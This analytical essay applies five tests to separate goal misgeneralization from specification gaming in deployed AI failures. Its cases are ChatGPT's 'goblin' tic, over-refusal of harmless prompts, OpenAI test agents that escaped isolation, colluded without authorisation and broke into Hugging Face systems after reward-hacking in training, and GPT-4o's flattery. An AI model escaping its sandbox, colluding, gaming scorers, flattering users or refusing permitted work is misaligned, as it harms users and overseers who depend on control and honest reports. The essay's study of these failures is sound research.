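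A better model of routines would avoid this, but the result would depend on which model the observer chose. Orseau and colleagues accept that their definition of an agent is relative to the observer. One of their triangles headed for a balloon and then turned towards another. It counted as an agent if the observer's model allowed goals to change, and as a device if it did not.

A rougher check is more practical for a product. An investigator could write down one proxy goal, use it to predict the system's behaviour in new situations, and compare the accuracy of those predictions with that of a simple rule, such as "gives the same kind of answer as before". The investigator should also check the goal against training records, because the system is unlikely to have learned a goal that would have scored badly in training.

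### Grades between constructed and natural

A case that fails one test can still be informative, but what can be learned from it depends on which test it fails. Tests 1 and 5 concern how the case arose, so they can be used to grade it.

| Grade | Test 1 (trained for use) | Test 5 (arose in use) | Closest example from 2022 | What a confirmed case would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully constructed | Fails | Fails | CoinRun | Training can produce the wrong goal |
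| Constructed system, unarranged situation | Fails | Passes | Tree Gridworld | A system can reach a distinguishing situation without help |
| Ordinary system, arranged situation | Passes | Fails | Cultural Transmission | Training for another purpose can produce the wrong goal |
| Fully natural | Passes | Passes | None | The whole sequence can happen in use |

The two middle examples are only approximate. Tree Gridworld was never in use, although nobody arranged when its trees would run out. The Cultural Transmission agent was built for research, not for customers.

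Testing an ordinary system in an arranged situation is more useful for judging products than observing a specially built system in a situation nobody arranged. If a tester finds a wrong goal in a finished product, the product has already learned that goal, and usage records can help estimate how often situations will arise in which the wrong goal and the intended one lead to different behavior.

Tests 2, 3 and 4 each need their own verdict of pass, fail or unresolved. An incident that fails test 2 is specification gaming, and the developers should correct the feedback. An incident that fails test 3 is a capability failure. If an incident fails only test 4, the system did something its feedback would have penalised, but no single goal explains the behaviour, so it may be an ordinary mistake. All of these incidents belong in the log of failures needed to estimate the deployment share.

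Under this scheme, InstructGPT is an ordinary system, but whether it counts as a naturally occurring case is unresolved. It passes test 1 and probably test 3, while tests 2, 4 and 5 remain open. Good evidence that labellers would have preferred a refusal would make it a much stronger candidate, even if the question came from a tester.

### Whether the tests guarantee an empty list

People outside the companies can rarely show that an incident passes tests this strict, because they can't see the feedback, question the labellers or retrain the model. Sceptics can therefore usually dismiss goal misgeneralization as a laboratory curiosity, but an empty list of natural cases is weak evidence that the failure is rare. If 100 natural cases had occurred and each had an independent 1% chance of becoming public with enough detail to pass, there would still be a 37% chance of an empty list.

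Developers are in a much better position. OpenAI could have settled test 2 for the shoplifting tips by showing labellers the tips next to a polite refusal and asking which they preferred under the original training instructions. About 200 independent judgments would give an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 split. That means five judgments on similar questions from each of 40 labellers, or somewhat more, because one person's judgments are not independent. It would be best to do this soon after an incident, because OpenAI's instructions changed during the project and labellers move on to other jobs. The company could run test 3 with a little extra training, test 4 with new prompts, and test 5 with its usage records.

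Dropping tests would add cases to the list, but most would be other kinds of failure. The list would include every chatbot that flatters users because labellers liked flattery if test 2 were dropped, and many ordinary mistakes if test 4 were. A better option is to lower the standard of proof and accept a case that probably passes all five tests, as long as whoever reports it explains which ones are in doubt.

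A drawback of Test 5 is that a company that tests its products thoroughly will find many failures before its customers do, so its cases will get a lower grade than those of a careless company. Recording how common the tester's situation is in actual use can reduce this problem. A failure that a tester found with a question thousands of customers also ask is nearly as good as a natural case, while one that took weeks of deliberate searching to find is much closer to a constructed case.

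## Candidate cases from systems in use

A few failures of AI products are public in enough detail to apply the five tests, which concern the purpose of the training (test 1), the feedback (test 2), the system's ability to do the intended thing (test 3), a single proxy goal that predicts its behaviour (test 4), and how the situation arose (test 5). Test 2 causes most of the difficulty, because in several of the best-documented incidents the developer found that its own rewards had encouraged the behaviour.

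### ChatGPT's goblins

In November 2025, ChatGPT users complained that the model had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

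Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI noticed that they were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblins as the average response without the setting:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

OpenAI traced this to a reward signal it had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. When the company compared outputs for the same problem, the signal tended to give higher scores to those with "goblin" or "gremlin", and it did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI doesn't say how much higher the scores were. A signal with no preference would favour the creature words in about half of the datasets. A share of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, and the probability of getting 16 or more out of 21 by chance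 is only about 1%, if the datasets are independent.

In the Nerdy setting, the model's references to goblins are specification gaming. The reward favoured them, and the setting's instructions also called for playful language.

The other third of the mentions is harder to classify. Some were presumably legitimate, since people ask about goblins. But OpenAI tracked the words during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in samples with and without the Nerdy instructions, even though the faulty reward applied only to samples with them.

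Equal relative growth is what one would expect if training had raised the model's general inclination to use the word. Suppose training adds a constant δ to the model's score for "goblin" in every context. If the word is rare, its probability p becomes roughly

p × e^δ,

which is the same multiple of p everywhere. With a multiple of three, goblins might go from 1% to 3% of Nerdy responses and from 0.01% to 0.03% of the others. The Nerdy instructions accompanied every output that this signal scored, so they were a fixed feature. "Use creature metaphors for users who want a nerd" and "use creature metaphors" earned the same reward.

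This case has the structure of goal misgeneralization, except that the reward was wrong to begin with. Test 2 is whether the feedback would have penalised goblins outside the Nerdy setting, and merely not rewarding them does not count as a penalty. OpenAI says that the Nerdy signal stood out in the audit, which suggests that its other signals rewarded goblins less, but they may have neither rewarded nor penalised them. Running the same comparison on the signals that apply without the Nerdy instructions would show whether they penalised goblins.

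The habit could also spread through training data, because developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for later models to copy. OpenAI found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. To the extent that GPT-5.5 was copying its examples, its training feedback had favored these mentions.

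### Whether a verbal habit is a goal

Even if the feedback outside the Nerdy setting had penalised goblins, test 4 would still be a problem. To meet Shah and colleagues' standard for attributing a goal, ChatGPT would have to mention goblins in nearly every answer, and it mentioned them far less often.

A goal also shows in how a system deals with obstacles, as it did in CoinRun. A model with the goal of mentioning goblins might steer conversations towards folklore, or get around an instruction to avoid the subject. OpenAI describes much more passive behaviour, in which the model used the word too often in metaphors. In Orseau and colleagues' terms, this looks more like a device than an agent.

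OpenAI's attempt to suppress the goblin mentions could help show whether they reflect a habit or a goal. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it as forbidding talk of goblins and several other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. If the mentions almost stopped under this instruction, they were probably just a habit. If they continued in another form, such as mentions of creatures missing from the list, the case for a goal would be stronger. OpenAI calls the instruction a mitigation but gives no figures for its effect.

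The Decoder also shows that when OpenAI's chief scientist asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters, the result looked more like a goblin. This is the only example in which a goblin seems to have replaced what the user wanted, and it could equally be a badly drawn unicorn.

The goblin case easily passes the remaining tests. OpenAI trained the models for use, the models could answer without mentioning creatures, and ordinary users encountered the habit. The case therefore shows that behaviour learned in one narrow condition can spread through a widely used product, and that the developer can take months to find out why. However, the reward was faulty and the behaviour is hardly a goal.

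### Refusing to help kill a process

A chatbot that refuses to tell a programmer how to kill a process, which means stopping a program, has apparently reacted to the word "kill". The intended goal is to refuse harmful requests, and the proxy goal is to refuse requests that contain alarming words. The two goals usually lead to the same response as long as alarming words occur mostly in harmful requests, a correlation that can arise without anyone deliberately creating it.

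XSTest, a benchmark that Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests for this failure. It pairs safe prompts that contain alarming words with unsafe counterparts, to see whether a system can tell what the user intends (*CourtGuard*, 2026). It contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones (*Safety for Whom?*, 2026).

Some of the largest models now rarely refuse XSTest's safe prompts. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google thousands of benchmark prompts in August 2026. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, or one to seven of the 250. A model that refused every prompt containing an alarming word would have refused nearly all of them, so the proxy goal fails test 4 for these six models.

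Smaller models still react to single words. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, studied eight open-weight models with roughly 1 to 27 billion parameters. They took harmless prompts that a model refused, found a word that seemed to be driving the refusal, and replaced it with a harmless-sounding synonym. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points, which is consistent with no effect.

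This is good evidence for test 3. The request means the same after the replacement, so a model that now answers it already had the ability to do so. It's weaker evidence for test 4, because the drop was only 3 points in the least sensitive model, and even a 28-point drop may leave many refusals caused by some other feature of the prompt.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues added an unrelated alarming word to the end of harmless prompts that one model almost always answered. The refusal rate was 37 points higher than when they added a neutral word. When the model refused, it nearly always discussed the added word as though the user had asked about it. The model may have followed a cue, or it may have misread a confusing request and applied the right rule to the wrong reading, which would make the refusal a failure of comprehension.

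*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit from May, also attributes refusals to surface words. Several of the models it covers refused a larger share of XSTest's obviously harmless prompts than of OR-Bench's prompts, whose potential for harm is ambiguous. Something other than harm must be influencing these models, plausibly the wording. But the two benchmarks differ in other ways too, so replacing a single word in a prompt isolates the effect of wording much better.

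### When refusing a harmless request is what the feedback wanted

The six production models did much worse on FalseReject, a more recent collection of prompts for measuring over-refusal. Jordan reports that they refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of its prompts. These refusals could be stronger examples of the same failure, but they could also be what the developers' feedback encouraged.

Suppose that the feedback punishes answering a harmful request c times as heavily as refusing a harmless one, and that a model puts the probability of harm at p. Refusing costs less on average when

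p × c > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (1 + c).

If c is 19, the model should refuse whenever it estimates the chance of harm at above 5%. Up to 95% of the refusals just above that threshold would then involve harmless requests, though each would still be the best response to the feedback. A capable model should put p close to zero for the programmer's question, so refusing it would have scored badly under almost any sensible weighting. XSTest's prompts are therefore better candidates for goal misgeneralization than ambiguous prompts, even though models refuse fewer of them.

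*RefusalBench* (2026) includes a tier of benign biology research prompts, of which Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. Each figure comes from only 12 prompts with five attempts each, so it is weak evidence about biology questions in general. A company worried about biological weapons may also have decided to accept the refusal of many legitimate biologists' requests. If so, the behaviour fails test 2.

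Companies often put a separate classifier in front of a language model to block certain requests before the model sees them, so some refusals don't come from the model itself. Jordan logged these blocks separately and found that they accounted for most of the refusals recorded for Claude Opus 5 on the hard part of OR-Bench. The classifier has its own training data and feedback, and possibly its own misleading correlations. Since the user sees much the same thing either way, someone diagnosing a refusal from the outside could easily examine the wrong system.

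For test 5, the benchmarks are arranged situations, with prompts that people wrote or selected because they look dangerous. But the clearest of these situations also arise in use, as when programmers ask how to kill processes. Cultural Transmission, by contrast, relies on an unlikely situation in which the agent's partner is misleading.

Refusals of plainly harmless requests are the only candidates here that probably pass test 2. The missing evidence is a training record showing how often alarming words appeared in harmless requests and how the feedback scored refusals of those requests.

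### What training had rewarded before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had directed them to. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated when each should have been working alone, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's automated scorer worked.

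None of this improved the agents' scores. They could already produce answers that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted, but they wrongly believed that it would also check how they had obtained them. Their wasted effort somewhat resembles the CoinRun agent running past the coin. But Test 2 concerns how the training feedback would have treated such behaviour, and earning nothing extra on one evaluation doesn't mean the behaviour would have been marked down in training.

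OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was asked during training to recreate a software package. It obtained the original, submitted a copy and received a high reward. Elaborate cheating of this general kind became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, and the training then reinforced it. OpenAI says this "may have contributed" to what happened in July. On that account, the cheating fails test 2 and is specification gaming.

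Impossible tasks probably made it worse. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from those 198. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. If honest work on an impossible task always scores zero, and an attempt to cheat succeeds with probability q, then feedback that looks only at the result favours cheating however small q is. To reverse this, developers need a penalty for cheating, c, such that

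d × c > q,

where d is the chance of catching it and success earns 1 point. OpenAI is also trying to make honesty pay, by expanding graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task or stopping safely.

### How much faulty feedback a case can contain

When training rewards cheating by mistake, it is harder to define goal misgeneralisation and to judge whether a case qualifies. Copying a software package in training is very different from attacking another company, so the agents extended what they had learned to a new setting. Under one description, they had learned to do whatever the scorer would pass, which is what the feedback taught, so nothing misgeneralised. Under another, the faulty rewards taught a narrow trick, and applying it to other people's systems was a separate failure. The published definitions exclude the case under either description because they require correct feedback.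 They exclude the goblins outside the Nerdy setting for the same reason.

The definitions also don't specify how much faulty feedback disqualifies a case. If one reward in 10,000 is wrong, a training run with a million scored attempts contains about 100 errors. If a single error were enough to disqualify a run, hardly any commercial system could count as a case of goal misgeneralization, because nobody's feedback is perfect.

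A more useful rule would depend on whether the errors caused the behaviour. Developers could find and remove the faulty rewards, retrain, and see whether the behaviour still appears. If it does, the correct part of the feedback was enough to produce it, and the case is a candidate again. This experiment takes little compute for a small model but an enormous amount for a large one. A single retrained model could also differ from the original by chance.

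### Agents that were supposed to work alone

The agents' unauthorised communication is a better candidate than their cheating. OpenAI trains some of its models to delegate work to other agents and talk to them through a dedicated tool. It found that, in rare cases during training, agents without that tool contacted each other by other means. OpenAI believes this began as a generalization from the multi-agent training.

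If that is right, the intended goal was to cooperate when the task allows it, and the proxy goal was to cooperate with any agent within reach. While isolation worked, agents could reach each other only when cooperation was allowed, so both goals led to the same behaviour. The feedback on cooperative tasks may have been entirely correct. The agents caused the test shift themselves by becoming skilled enough to find each other, much as the agent in Tree Gridworld became skilled enough to run out of trees.

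OpenAI reports that severe forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, then became more common over a training run, which weakens the case. Agents may just have become better at finding each other, but they may instead have scored higher when they shared what they knew. If so, the feedback was by then rewarding the behaviour, which had become specification gaming. Because the communication took place during training, its rewards should be on record. OpenAI could compare the scores of agents that communicated with those of agents that worked alone on the same tasks, much as it compared outputs with and without goblins. For InstructGPT's shoplifting tips, by contrast, someone would have to reconstruct the missing judgment.

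The independent investigators couldn't settle this, since the origins of the behaviour in training were outside their agreed scope. Wijk and colleagues do provide evidence for test 4. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the shared message board during the attack quickly joined in. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to produce information for the others, which fits a goal of helping other agents better than a goal of passing their own test. But OpenAI quotes agents that found the board, judged the activity unethical and declined to take part. Many of those that joined also expected the shared research to be useful, so it is difficult to separate helping others from seeking a pass.

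The incident only partly passes test 1. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, although the investigators understood that nobody had built it to display dangerous tendencies. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product. The incident clearly fails test 5, because the agents were taking part in an internal evaluation. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. A failure rate from the internal evaluation would therefore be a very poor estimate of the rate in the product.

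### GPT-4o's flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. Pleasing the user is a much more recognisable goal than mentioning goblins, and it would predict the model's behaviour in a wide range of conversations. OpenAI trained the model for use, and ordinary users ran into the problem. The model was evidently able to behave better, because a change to its instructions reduced much of the harm before the update was fully withdrawn.

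The case still fails test 2. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Each change in the update had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. If this is right, the model learned what its combined feedback rewarded, and the remedy is to fix the feedback.

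Without OpenAI's account of the rewards, an observer could easily have mistaken the flattery for goal misgeneralization. The company's standard evaluations generally looked good, and so did the trial with a small number of users. The observer would have seen a model that did well in testing and then competently pursued something its designers didn't want.

### The verdicts

The goblin case has two rows in the table because the faulty reward applied only in the Nerdy setting. The Hugging Face incident also has two, one for the cheating and one for the communication.

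| Candidate | Test 1: trained for use | Test 2: feedback would have penalised it | Test 3: could have done the intended thing | Test 4: one proxy goal predicts it | Test 5: arose in use | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins in the Nerdy setting | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | Specification gaming |
| Goblins elsewhere | Pass | Unresolved | Pass | Fail | Pass | Spread of a wrongly rewarded habit |
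| Refusals of plainly harmless requests | Pass | Probably pass | Pass | Fail for the six production models, unresolved for smaller ones | Pass for common questions, fail for benchmark prompts | Possible goal misgeneralization in smaller models |
| Cheating by OpenAI's agents | Partly | Fail | Probably pass | Unresolved | Fail | Specification gaming |
| Unauthorised communication between the agents | Partly | Unresolved | Pass | Unresolved | Fail | Possible goal misgeneralization |
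| GPT-4o's flattery | Pass | Fail | Pass | Probably pass | Pass | Specification gaming |

Cheating probably passes test 3, assuming the intended behaviour on an impossible task was to stop and say so. Some agents declined to go along with the others, which suggests that the model was able to stop.

All but one of the rows concern OpenAI. That probably reflects the company's willingness to publish what it found in its training records more than any special tendency of its models. Failures rarely become candidates if they occur at companies that publish less. Published accounts may also lean towards specification gaming, because a company can find a faulty reward by searching its records, remove it, and then describe the problem as fixed. If the feedback was correct, there is no such fault to find.

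### What incident collections record

Cases chosen for their detailed documentation can't show what share of failures in deployed systems comes from goal misgeneralization. Estimating that share requires a log of all kinds of failures. Public collections of failures exist, but none of those examined here classifies causes in enough detail to identify goal misgeneralization.

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, a large, community-driven collection. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes its entries as alleged harms or near-harms involving an AI system. That criterion would probably exclude the goblins and many refusals. A share calculated from the database would describe only reported harmful failures, which may have a different mix of causes from failures in general.

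Some of the database's entries also have codes for technical causes, under a scheme called Goals, Methods and Failures. The causes include "concept drift", in which the world changes after training, and "distributional bias", in which the training data represent some cases badly. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) describes the scheme's elements as general categories at this stage. An assistant that kept booking restaurants during a pandemic could reasonably go under concept drift. So could a sales forecast that became less accurate when people stopped going out, although nobody would attribute a goal to it. Counting the entries under each cause therefore wouldn't isolate goal misgeneralization, even if every entry had a code.

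More categories wouldn't help much, because annotators work from public reports, which rarely describe the training feedback. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) notes that such reports are uncertain and that the scheme lets annotators mark how confident they are in a cause. It also notes that a system may change during an incident. The goblin problem lasted from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, with a faulty reward at one stage and contaminated examples at another, so an annotator could count it as one incident or several and give a different cause each time.

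Early reports can also be wrong about motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* said the agents' goal was to steal test solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts, later concluded that learning about the scorer mattered more than stealing solutions. An annotator who relied on the earlier report would have recorded a different proxy goal.

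METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 is a smaller collection. According to The Decoder, it documents 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments, invented results and attempts to cover up what the agent had done. These labels describe behaviour, and any of them could apply to either specification gaming or goal misgeneralization. The collection also leaves out failures that don't look deliberate, including most ordinary errors, so it would exaggerate the share of failures that involve a wrong goal.

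Even if every incident had a diagnosis, 44 incidents would be too few to estimate the share of goal misgeneralization precisely. If 11 turned out to be goal misgeneralization, the 95% interval for the share would run from roughly 15% to 40%, and if none did, the share could still be as high as 6.6%. Both calculations treat the incidents as a random sample, which they are not.

METR has proposed investigations that would supply the missing diagnoses. It wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the most serious ones. Those researchers would search the training data for similar behaviour, check whether particular training runs had reinforced it, and ideally retrain models with parts of the data removed. This would do much to settle test 2.

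Such investigations would also be slow. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident took six days on OpenAI's premises and about $400,000 worth of computing for analysis, and it did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. If goal misgeneralization accounted for about 10% of logged failures, a random sample of 100 would be enough to estimate its share as between 5% and 18%. At a month each, those 100 investigations would take one team more than eight years. METR understandably suggests investigating only the most serious incidents, which would teach companies a lot about those incidents but would not give them a random sample.
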